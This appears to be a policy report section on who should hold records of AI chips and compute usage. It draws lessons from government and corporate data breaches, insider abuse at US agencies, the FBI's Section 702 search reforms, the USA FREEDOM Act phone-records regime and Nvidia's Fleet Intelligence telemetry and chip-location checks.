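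The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by government and industry experts, found that the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The group also breached the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS and was then preparing to tighten export controls. A former Commerce official called her a "particularly important target" for Beijing, as quoted in *Chinese hackers breach email of Commerce Secretary Raimondo and State Department officials* (Nakashima, Harris and Menn, 2023).

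The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using a detailed access log available only to customers who paid extra. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

This breach is hard to classify as governmental or corporate, because the emails belonged to government departments but the servers and the stolen key were Microsoft's. If BIS kept its chip records on a commercial cloud, they would be exposed to the cloud company's mistakes as well as BIS's.

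The second theft was from telephone companies. Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials also link to China, broke into at least nine American carriers over about two years, according to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). China denied involvement. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

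Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* explains that a 1994 law requires American carriers to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. The Salt Typhoon hackers reached some of the carriers' wiretap systems. This matters for custody because an intruder who can see wiretap requests may learn whom the government suspects, which could be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than millions of ordinary call records.

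Compute records would have the same weakness if cloud companies kept them and BIS could demand them. If BIS asked the hypothetical Malaysian company for its file on one customer, anyone reading the company's correspondence with BIS would know that the customer was under investigation and could warn the customer. The company would have to guard these requests at least as carefully as the files.

Leaving records with many companies limits what a thief gets from a single break-in, but Salt Typhoon broke into nine carriers, and the stolen Microsoft key could open almost any mailbox on the company's email service. The size of each loss depended largely on how many records one key or login could open, which is a design choice for both companies and governments. These cases cannot show which kind of custodian suffers more breaches, because they are all known failures or near misses, and nobody has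 counted the databases that were not breached.

### What a stolen chip registry would reveal

None of these intruders is known to have been looking for a chip registry, so what an adversary would gain from one has to be inferred. The addresses of the largest sites would probably add little, because big data centres are hard to hide from satellites and planning offices. The number of chips at each site is harder to learn. With the counts and the owners' names, an adversary could rank a country's data centres by importance and choose which to spy on or, in a war, attack first. It could also find small sites that look unimportant in satellite images.

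A stolen registry would also reveal gaps in enforcement, much as OPM's files exposed CIA officers. The Chinese government can find out which American chips are running in Chinese data centres. It could then look up those chips in the registry by their identifiers and see where the US government believes they are.

Suppose smugglers have moved 500 of the Malaysian company's 16,000 accelerators to Shenzhen, and then steal a copy of the registry. If it still lists all 500 in Johor, they know their route is safe to use again. If BIS has marked 40 as missing, and all 40 passed through the same reseller, they know which reseller to drop. Past inspection dates would show them which sites BIS rarely visits.

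An intruder who could edit the registry might end the investigation by changing those 40 entries from "missing" to "verified", without needing a new route. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that the hackers at OPM had altered personnel files or invented new ones, although there was no evidence that they had. BIS could detect the change by comparing the entries with an offline copy, but only if it made the comparison routinely or already suspected a change.

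Chip data goes out of date faster than personnel data. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the OPM files would remain useful to China until the people in them "age off", and stolen fingerprints cannot be replaced. An accelerator may be obsolete in about five years, and a training schedule in a few months. A single theft from a chip registry would therefore do less lasting damage than the OPM theft did. An intruder who stayed for eleven months would be much more dangerous than a single theft, because the intruder would see each update as it arrived.

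### Limiting the loss

The simplest defence is to collect less. After the OPM theft, the House committee recommended that agencies use Social Security numbers less. CISA's tool held descriptions of dangerous chemicals and of the alarms protecting them. In 2013 the department also moved case management from a separate system into the tool, which added the department's correspondence with the companies. A chip registry needs each chip's identifier, owner, site and date of last check, but not the site's security plan or utilisation history.

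Data minimisation can make it harder to warn people after a breach, however. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so it could not tell them about the intrusion directly. It had to ask their employers to pass on a letter or supply the missing addresses. Holding less data on 500,000 people was worth this difficulty, but the rules should specify in advance who will warn the people affected.

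Encryption protected the chemical files because the intruder could not reach the keys. It would do much less against someone with a working login, like OPM's second intruder, because a system decrypts records for anyone logged in as an authorised user. Limiting how many records each login can retrieve would help more. An inspector checking a shipment needs to look up a few hundred chips, so the system could require a second official's approval for any larger request. This would also limit misuse by authorised staff.

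A registry that deletes its data early should still keep records of who opened which file. Nobody knows what the first attackers took from OPM because the agency lacked logs. Microsoft normally kept its logs for 30 days, and the review board heard that the email theft might therefore have begun before the published date of 15 May. Access logs take up little space and contain almost no information about chips, so a registry could keep them for years after deleting the entries they refer to.

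It is harder to decide how soon to delete the entries themselves, because investigations are slow and a smuggling case may depend on where a chip was three years ago. BIS could delete its own copies of older entries and rely on exporters, which must keep theirs for five years. Investigators would then have to request old records from each company, and some might be missing, but a thief would have to break into every company to steal them all.

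## Insider abuse of government databases and the controls against it

A registry's staff need to read its records to do their jobs, so the registry has to rely on rules about what they may look up and on somebody noticing when they break those rules. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from American intelligence and tax agencies.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

In 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, how often its staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported 12 substantiated cases since January 2003. In at least eight, the employee had spied on a spouse, a lover or a former girlfriend. One analyst had searched a country's telephone numbers to practise its language.

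Four of the 12 reported themselves, two of them around the time of a polygraph (lie detector) test, and a polygraph exposed one more. Audits of the search logs found another four. The agency's compliance office found one, and a tip led to another. The inspector general did not explain how the last was discovered.

The audits could catch abuse quickly. One caught a service member four days after he used his first day of access to look up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. But another employee eavesdropped on foreign women from about 1998 to 2003, until one of them suspected that he was listening to her calls and told one of his colleagues. A company would be unlikely to notice that an official had read its utilisation history.

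Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. The other five received penalties ranging from a written reprimand to a demotion with two months on half pay. At least six cases went to the Justice Department, but the inspector general mentioned no prosecutions.

In one case, software prevented part of the misuse. An employee entered his own home phone number and his foreign girlfriend's number. The system blocked the search on his number because it belonged to an American, but it ran the search on hers.

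Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for a large agency, but the count includes only people who were caught or confessed. The FBI, which also relies on staff to report their own violations in some investigative work, told GAO (2026) that self-reporting probably produces an undercount. If a third of the known NSA offenders came forward themselves, others probably kept quiet.

### The tax returns

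Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), took the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of the country's wealthiest people and gave them to the *New York Times* and the news organisation ProPublica. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and on 29 January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-IRS contractor gets five years in prison* (2024). Five years was the maximum for the single charge he faced, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Tax Return Leaker’s Five-Year Sentence Fair, DOJ Argues* (2025), which covered his appeal.

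Littlejohn was a harder problem than the NSA employees because he planned how to evade the controls. Prosecutors said he used broad search terms to hide whose returns he wanted and avoided the alarms the IRS had set for large downloads.

The judge said that the sentence must "deter others who might feel an obligation to break the law", WSVN reported. Such people may be the hardest to deter. An official who thought an AI company was endangering the public might be willing to go to prison for publishing its training plans, and punishing the official would not undo the disclosure.

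### How the FBI searched for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each person. These include messages exchanged with Americans. The FBI receives data on about 3% of the targets. Its staff may search the data for an American's name, number or email address, but only if they have specific reasons to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for these searches every year.

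In 2018 the court found that the FBI's repeated improper searches violated both the statute and the Constitution, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The violations continued, and in 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department reported improper searches on members of Congress, people arrested during the summer 2020 protests and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. FBI staff also ran over 20,000 searches on people affiliated with groups suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. When the government released the court's April 2022 opinion a year later, the *Washington Post* put the total at more than 278,000 improper searches.

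The FBI changed its search system in stages:

- **Written justification.** From 2019 staff had to give a reason before they could read the results of a search for an American, but they could pick it from a menu. The court doubted that this achieved much, so in late 2021 the FBI made them write the reason out. Some staff then found ways to read the results without entering one. Since September 2023 they have had to write the reason before the search will run.
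- **Opt-in searching.** The system used to include Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it, so staff could break the rules without knowing. In mid-2021 the FBI reversed the default.
- **Approval.** A "batch job" runs many searches at once on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. From June 2021 an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 every batch. A law of April 2024 required a lawyer or supervisor to approve each search for an American.
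- **Audits.** The same law required the Justice Department to check every search that the FBI labels as being for an American within 180 days. Previously its lawyers had reviewed only some of them.

ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) brings the FBI's yearly count up to November 2025.

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
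| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The searches also met the legal standard more often. Of those the Justice Department reviewed, 9.4% failed it in 2021 and 3.1% in 2022. In the year from April 2024, 68 of 9,089 (0.7%) failed it, 37 of them because of typing errors. Another 59 broke procedural rules, mostly because nobody had approved them in advance. PCLOB, the government's privacy oversight board, concluded in 2026 that pre-approval had helped reduce violations.

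### Why the count fell

Between 2021 and 2024, the number of FBI searches fell more than 500-fold, while the share found improper fell about twelvefold. This suggests that improper searches declined mostly because the FBI searched less often rather than more carefully. The comparison is rough because reviewers saw only a sample of the searches in the earlier years.

Some of the missing searches were accidental. In April 2022 the court found that opt-in searching was the "only apparent explanation" for the first steep decline. The 2021 figure was also unusually high because a single investigation into foreign hacking of American infrastructure accounted for most of that year's increase.

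The counting rules also exaggerate the fall. If a batch of 50 searches includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. Staff ran 51 batch jobs between March and May 2022 and none between December 2023 and February 2024. The figures in the table exclude repeated searches for the same term. An earlier count that included them gave 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022.

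Staff may also have stopped making searches they should have made. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they feared missing threats as a result. They blamed the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline, which some staff called "FISA jail". Nobody who ran searches admitted to being reluctant personally, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had analysed the decline in searches. Inspectors using a chip registry could also search less, and so find fewer smuggled chips, if they came to see each search as a risk to their careers.

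### Searches that escaped the count

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's search system that let users viewing a foreign target's messages pick one of the target's correspondents from a list and read what the two had written to each other. The lawyers decided this counted as a search, but the system had never recorded it as one or asked for a justification. They thought most uses would have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed a search staff had already made, but they could not check without records.

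The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to log each use. Just Security pointed out that it is unclear how long staff had been using the filter before the lawyers found out. In March 2026 the court reportedly found that the FBI was using a similar tool without tracking the searches. The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown. The last two figures in the table are best read as minimums.

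This weakness would matter for any registry that relies on audits. The Justice Department's lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's system. They audit logs that the FBI sends them, and those logs cannot reveal a type of search that the system does not log. The lawyers have found some problem features by watching agents use the system during visits. Auditors of a chip registry should be able to use the system themselves and test whether every way of reading a record is logged.

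The FBI's record is also mainly evidence about mistakes. It decided more than 800 cases under its disciplinary procedure between June 2023 and November 2024, and found negligence in only six. In one of the six, an employee had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a justification. Over roughly the same period, the FBI referred one other employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct. The reforms probably reduce careless searches, but these figures are weak evidence of how well they would work against deliberate abuse like Littlejohn's.

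### Insiders at companies

Insiders can also abuse records held by companies. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up private contact details for an account that criticised the royal family, and a Saudi official had rewarded him with money and a luxury watch. Prosecutors accused a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, although his job did not involve users' private data. He flew to Saudi Arabia before they charged him.

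Saudi officials got information from Twitter by bribing an employee, without serving the company with a legal order. A foreign government could likewise bribe a technician at the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company for the start-up's utilisation history. The company's lawyers would have no demand to contest, and no outside auditor would check the company's logs unless the law provided for it.

### What an insider could do with compute records

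Suppose the Malaysian company is publicly traded and sends BIS its utilisation readings every month. The start-up, which rents 10,000 of the 16,000 accelerators, cancels its contract. The BIS official who monitors the company sees utilisation collapse weeks before investors hear about it, and sells the shares.

None of the FBI's controls would have stopped this, because the official was supposed to read the file, had a truthful reason and would have received approval. An auditor would find nothing odd in the access log without comparing it with the official's share dealings. BIS could ban these officials from owning shares in chip, cloud and AI companies, and require them to disclose their brokerage accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, already makes its staff clear their trades in advance. Such rules would not stop an official from tipping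 off a friend.

Now suppose that another official, with no role in the case, opens the company's licence application, sees that it plans to buy 8,000 more accelerators, and tells a competitor. Access controls work much better here. If officials can open only the files assigned to them, this official would never see the plan. If all staff can open the application but the system logs each access, investigators can at least start with a list of people who opened it.

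Whether an audit would catch the leak before the competitor used it depends on how many searches the auditors check. If they check a random 2%, a leaker who needs only one search has a 2% chance of being checked. Someone who looks up a former partner 30 times has a chance of

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

Random checks are better at catching habitual snooping than a single valuable leak. The FBI now runs about 175 searches for Americans a week, few enough for the Justice Department to review every one it knows about. The department could not have reviewed all of the nearly three million searches in 2021.

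| Control | Prevents or detects? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to assigned files | Prevents browsing | Misuse of an assigned file |
| Opt-in searching | Prevents accidents | Any deliberate search |
| Written justification | Deters misuse and helps auditors detect it | A plausible lie |
| Second person's approval | Prevents misuse by one person | Collusion, or an approver who does not look closely |
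| Limit on records per login | Prevents large thefts | Slow copying |
| Audit of access logs | Detects misuse afterwards | Unlogged searches, and misuse of files read legitimately |
| Share-ownership ban and account checks | Prevents and detects insider trading | Trades by friends |

Approval prevents misuse only if the software enforces it. In the FBI's system, the user types in the approver's name and the date, and 49 searches in the year from April 2024 went ahead without the required approval. A chip registry could keep a file locked until a second official released it from a separate login, or could split the decryption key between the two officials. The registry should also protect the access log from the people whose activity it records, ideally so that even administrators cannot alter it unnoticed.

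Abuse that starts at the top, such as a minister seeking damaging information about a critic's company, is harder to guard against. Under the 2024 law, the FBI's deputy director must personally approve searches for politicians and journalists, and political appointees may not take part in the decision. But whether a deputy director counts as a political appointee depends on how the government classifies the job. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI told the inspector general that it had appointed him to a career position.

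The FBI also keeps no record of requests that its deputy director refuses. Bongino's predecessor turned down several, and the inspector general could not find out what they were. The inspector general recommended recording every request and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. A list of refused requests would be one of the few ways to discover that someone senior had been trying to misuse a chip registry.

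## US phone records: from a government database to storage by companies

The controls on FBI searches left the data with the government. In 2015 Congress went further with Americans' phone records and changed who held them. Until November of that year, the NSA kept its own copy of call records from several phone companies. After that, the companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order naming a suspect's number before they would search for it. This is one of the clearest practical examples of companies holding data and the government getting access on demand.

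### The NSA's copy

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a business to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted that nearly all of a phone company's call records could be relevant. Under its orders, which it renewed about every 90 days, certain companies sent the NSA new records every day, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014). Each record gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what the callers said, their names or the cell tower a mobile phone had used. Most of the calls were between people inside the United States.

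The companies already created these records for billing. The NSA wanted its own copy because each company sees only its own network, while a chain of contacts may run through several. The agency converted the records to one format, kept them for five years and could follow a chain across companies with a single search.

Clarke, Morell and colleagues (2013) reported in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* that the NSA's copy covered only some of the records of a few companies. A search that found no link between a suspect and anyone in the United States could therefore have missed one in records the NSA did not have.

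### The search rules and how they failed

Analysts could search the database only by starting from a "seed", normally a phone number. One of 22 designated NSA officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation on a court-approved list. The software then returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop) and, if the analyst wanted, a third hop. The court set these rules but did not review individual searches. In 2012 the NSA used 288 seeds, which led to 12 tips to the FBI.

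That year the court also let the NSA run all approved seeds automatically and copy the results into a separate "corporate store", which had much weaker rules than the original database. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting the person they looked up. Its records had no expiry date, and the court exempted these searches from the audit trail requirement. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated that 300 seeds a year could put the complete calling records of 1.5 million phone numbers into the store.

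The NSA also broke the strict rules for years. In 2009 the court learned that the agency had been checking incoming records against an "alert list" of numbers for two and a half years, although almost 90% of the numbers on the list did not meet the suspicion standard. Analysts had separately searched for 2,373 foreign numbers without the required finding, and some analysts did not know they were searching this database. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Judge Reggie Walton found the violations unintentional, but from March to September 2009 he required the agency to get court approval for each search.

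### The options in 2013 and 2014

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. President Obama appointed a review group of two former security officials, Richard Clarke and Michael Morell, and three legal scholars. The group found no official attempt to suppress dissent. It was more worried that later officials might misuse such a database or that an outsider might break into it. It recommended that phone companies or a private third party hold the records, and that the government get a court order to see any of them.

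The group's main argument for leaving the records with the phone companies was that the NSA would take in far fewer of them, which would reduce both the risk of abuse and the public's fear of it. Alexander told the group that the NSA had seriously considered this model itself. The group also saw three drawbacks: searching several companies' databases quickly would be hard, some companies might delete records too soon, and the work would cost the companies money. It thought engineers could largely solve the search problem. It hoped the companies would agree to keep the records voluntarily, but if they refused, Congress could require them to do so for up to two years at the government's expense.

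The group's fallback was a private third party that would receive records from all the companies, so the NSA could search them in one place without owning the database. The group would have allowed this only if searching company by company seriously undermined the programme, the programme proved to be of substantial value, and Congress expressly approved.

In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected the idea of having a third party hold the phone records. It foresaw problems with liability, accountability, oversight, data security and "mission creep", the gradual adoption of new purposes. The Board did not analyze these problems in detail, and most of them also apply to a government agency or a phone company. But a third party would have needed a copy of everyone's call records, so there would still have been a single bulk database.

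The Board also opposed making phone companies keep records for longer. It wanted the programme to end and the NSA to purge its database, since investigators could still get a suspect's records from a phone company through subpoenas, warrants and other existing powers. It had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Rachel Brand, a Board member, dissented because she did not want to end the programme without an adequate replacement. She expected the public to blame the intelligence agencies after the next large attack.

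In January 2014 Obama limited searches to two hops and asked the court to approve each seed in advance, which it began to do the next month. The Intercept (2015) reported that he favoured moving the records to phone companies or a third party, provided the government could still search them. He waited for Congress to act, although the Board pointed out a year later that he could end the programme himself. For almost two years, the NSA still held the database but needed a judge's approval for each seed. The two-hop limit and advance court approval therefore worked before the change of custodian, though they are often credited to it.

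### How the USA FREEDOM Act worked

A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk programme. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, and bulk collection stopped at the end of November. Under the new system:

1. The government applied to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court with a "specific selection term", usually a suspect's phone number.
2. A judge decided whether there was reasonable suspicion linking the number to international terrorism. In an emergency the Attorney General could authorise the search first and apply to the court within seven days.
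3. The NSA sent the number to phone companies, which searched their own records and returned the suspect's calls. An order could last 180 days, during which the companies sent new records daily.
4. The NSA extracted the numbers that had been in contact with the suspect and sent them back to the companies, which returned those people's records too. No judge reviewed the numbers used for this second hop.
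5. The NSA stored everything it received in its own systems.

The government paid the companies for this work. As the Board had advised, the Act did not require them to keep records for longer than they otherwise would.

Suppose a suspect's phone has been in contact with 75 others, and each of those with 75 more. One order would then give the NSA

75 + (75 × 75) = 5,700 numbers.

If one of the suspect's 75 contacts is a taxi firm with 20,000 customers, the total rises to 25,625. The number of records is much larger than the number of phones. If the suspect and the 75 contacts each make or receive 20 calls and texts a day, and the companies have kept 550 days of records, the order produces

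76 × 20 × 550 = 836,000 records.

The real totals were higher still. ODNI published them in its annual transparency reports.

| Year | Estimated targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million |

The 2017 figure works out at 13.4 million records per target, about 16 times as many as in the example. A target may use several phones, some contacts are busy lines like the taxi firm's, and the totals include duplicates, such as when two companies each record the same call. Even so, the NSA was receiving hundreds of millions of records a year under a law intended to end bulk collection. The law limited whom the agency could start from but not how many records it could receive.

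### The 2018 deletion and the end of the programme

In June 2018 the NSA (2018) announced that it had begun deleting every call record it had received under the Act. It had received about 685 million by the end of 2017. Some months before the announcement, its analysts had noticed irregularities in data from the phone companies and found that the companies had sent some records the agency had no authority to receive. The NSA could not separate these from the lawful records, so it decided to delete them all. Lawfare, a national security law publication, described the receipt of unauthorized records as a startling failure to carry out the Act.

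Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's top lawyer, told the *New York Times* that companies had returned some incorrect first-hop records. The NSA sent phone numbers from those records back to the companies for the second hop, and so collected the records of people with no connection to a suspect. The agency thought it had solved the problem, but documents obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union show that it received more unauthorised records in October 2018.

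The NSA's own staff had made the mistakes in 2009, but the trouble in 2018 started with the companies. This does not prove that companies are less careful with records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board said in its 2020 report that the error rate might have been higher or lower than for records the government collects under other laws, and that it had not had time to find out. The report also quotes a 2019 letter to senators about "the unique complexities of using these company-generated business records for intelligence purposes". Phone companies design their records to produce correct bills, and an error that does not affect a bill may go unnoticed for years.

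The NSA spent about $100 million on the programme between 2015 and 2019 and produced only 15 intelligence reports, at a cost of nearly $7 million each. Some members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote in a separate statement that just two of the reports gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation. The members blamed the poor results partly on changes in technology. By then many people were using messaging apps, whose messages do not appear in a phone company's call records.

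The NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020. The programme's end is weak evidence against storage by companies, because the records had limited use whoever kept them. The government's earlier bulk database had also produced little of value.

### The theft from AT&T

In July 2024 AT&T disclosed that thieves had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, about 110 million people. Most of the records covered May to October 2022. They showed which numbers each customer had been in contact with, how often, and the total length of the calls. For some customers they also included identifiers of phone masts, which a thief could use to work out roughly where the customer had been. The NSA had asked companies to remove these identifiers before sending records to the bulk programme.

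The thieves took the records in April 2024 from AT&T's account with Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data. The security firm Mandiant traced a wider series of thefts from Snowflake's customers to stolen passwords for accounts that required no second proof of identity. The lack of a second proof had also helped the intruders at OPM. AT&T reportedly paid a hacker about $370,000 to delete the data, but other copies may exist.

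The USA FREEDOM Act is not to blame for this theft, because AT&T was keeping call records long before 2015 and would have kept them even if the NSA had continued to hold a copy. Moving custody to the companies removed the NSA's copy as a target for thieves, but the companies' own records remained one. The theft does show how a legal duty to keep records for longer could expose more of them to theft. Federal rules required companies to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months, and most of the stolen records were older than that, so those rules don't explain why AT&T still had them. A two-year requirement, which the review group was willing to consider, would have made every company keep records of that age.

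### What this means for cloud companies

Leaving the records with the phone companies stopped the NSA from searching the whole collection at will. After 2015, a rogue analyst, or a president who wanted a critic's call records, would have needed a judge's approval or a compliant phone company, unless the target's records were already among the hundreds of millions that the NSA had received. How much protection the companies offer depends on whether they are willing to resist. In August 2013, Judge Claire Eagan noted that no company had challenged an order for bulk records, though the law let them do so.

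A similar law for compute would leave utilisation logs with the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company. An investigator could request the start-up's logs after persuading a judge that there was reason to suspect the start-up. The requests themselves would be a target for hackers like Salt Typhoon.

This arrangement works only when the investigator already has a suspect. The NSA could start from a terrorist's phone number. But an official may want to know whether anyone in Malaysia has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would then have no name to put in the order. Suppose the start-up rents 5,000 chips from each of two cloud companies instead of 10,000 from one. Each company would see about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations in the month, and neither would know that the total had passed the EU threshold. A government with its own database could add the two figures, provided the start-up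 used the same name for both accounts. Without such a database, a regulator would need companies to report large customers without being asked, starting well below the threshold, or to report anything suspicious about the chips.

The law should also limit whose data an order can cover. An investigator might reasonably ask for the start-up's logs and then for those of any customer with the same owner or bank account. If the order also covered everyone who had used the same reseller, it could expose hundreds of unrelated businesses, just as the taxi firm's number exposed its passengers. A judge should approve each extension to more customers, and the government should publish both the number of orders and the number of customers affected.

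Errors are likely too, because cloud companies, like phone companies, do not design their logs for investigators. An investigator who mistook the time a chip was busy for the number of operations it performed could wrongly accuse a customer of crossing a threshold. Companies should test their responses on sample requests before anyone relies on the data. Each record they send should carry a label naming the company, the order and the date, and anything derived from the record should keep that label. If a company made a mistake, the government could then delete only the affected records.

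How long cloud companies should keep detailed logs depends on what investigators need to prove. To show that a training run crossed a threshold, they need each customer's monthly computing total and the number of chips it used, but probably not second-by-second readings from every machine. A company could delete the detailed readings after 90 days unless it was ordered to preserve them, and keep the monthly totals for several years. A thief could learn from the totals roughly how much computing each customer had bought, but would get only the last three months of detailed readings.

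## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act: location records held by the chipmaker

A cloud company can report only on its own machines, but Nvidia sells chips to data centres around the world. It gives each chip a serial number and runs a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects readings from the chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks for smuggling of exported AI chips and would let the Commerce Department keep a record of their locations.

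### What Fleet Intelligence collects

To use Fleet Intelligence, a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine that contains Nvidia chips. The agent streams readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the data centre's staff view them on a dashboard. When Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, it described the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change a machine's settings.

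Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent sends. Some items identify the hardware, such as each chip's serial number and the machine's name and public internet address. The rest is mostly telemetry: how busy each chip is, its temperature and power draw, the energy it has used and the data it exchanges with neighbouring chips. The list includes no customer code, training data or model files.

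Nvidia could still learn a lot about a training run from the telemetry. Besides the standard utilisation counter, which tends to overstate a chip's work, Fleet Intelligence records how often the chip's tensor cores were active. Tensor cores do most of the arithmetic in AI training, so their activity is a much better guide to how many operations the chip performed. If the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company installed the agent, Nvidia could estimate the start-up's 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations more accurately than most outsiders.

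Catching smugglers would take only a serial number, proof that the chip is genuine, some evidence of its location and the time of its last contact. Nvidia collects more than this because it designed the service to help data centres find overheating and failing hardware. The anti-smuggling requirement came later, and so far Nvidia has not announced a reduced version of the service for that purpose.

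Customers can check what leaves their machines. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under an open licence, and its *Usage* guide explains how to write the readings to a local file instead of sending them. A single command also "unenrols" a machine, which stops it sending data. But the public code covers only the agent, so customers cannot use it to check what happens to the readings on Nvidia's servers.

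The customer chooses how long the service keeps its data, and the default is 365 days, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A cloud company would achieve little by deleting its own detailed readings after 90 days if Nvidia still had a year of them.

Nvidia also reuses some of the data. It said in May that it would continuously gather anonymous fault data from all its customers to build models that predict hardware failures. This seems reasonable, since every customer benefits from fewer breakdowns. But the *Data Collection Rationale* gives only a technical reason for collecting each item and sets no limits on which Nvidia employees may read the data or how else they may use it.

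### Checking a chip's identity

Serial numbers are easy to copy, so a smuggler could try to make an ordinary computer report the numbers of chips that had left the building. Fleet Intelligence guards against this with attestation, a test that a chip can pass only by using a secret key stored inside it:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its own firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
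2. The chip signs the measurements with its key. Nvidia can trace the signature to a certificate it issued.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
4. That service reports a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

The attestation check runs daily, or whenever the customer asks. It works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's two newest generations. Fleet Intelligence also accepts older chips, such as the Hopper-generation H100 and H200, but without attestation. Since the agent's code is public, someone with a rack of H100s could in principle alter it to report chips that were no longer there.

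Innocent errors can also look like fraud. According to its release notes, an early version of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, a Blackwell model. Nvidia fixed the bug, but an investigator who saw the same number twice might have concluded that someone had cloned a chip. The NSA had similar trouble with phone companies' billing records.

Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is, so a genuine Blackwell chip in Shenzhen would pass. The agent does report the machine's public internet address, but a smuggler could route the traffic through a server in Johor to make the machine appear to be in Malaysia. Data centres can label each machine with a "compute zone", such as a particular site, but the operator types in that label.

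### From delay to distance

A ping-based location check, which times the chip's signed reply to a server, avoids this problem. Suppose a server in Singapore pings one of the Malaysian company's chips in Johor and gets its reply after 2 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip can be at most

(300 × 2) ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres away.

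Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a straight line, a reply from there would take

(2 × 2,600) ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds.

The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen, whatever its internet address. Rerouting the traffic would only make the reply slower.

A slow reply proves much less. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, far enough to be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Johor behind a congested network. The server would have to try again at a quieter time, and if the replies stayed slow, someone would have to visit. Ping checks work well for clearing honest data centres, and inspectors can use them to decide which of the others to visit first.

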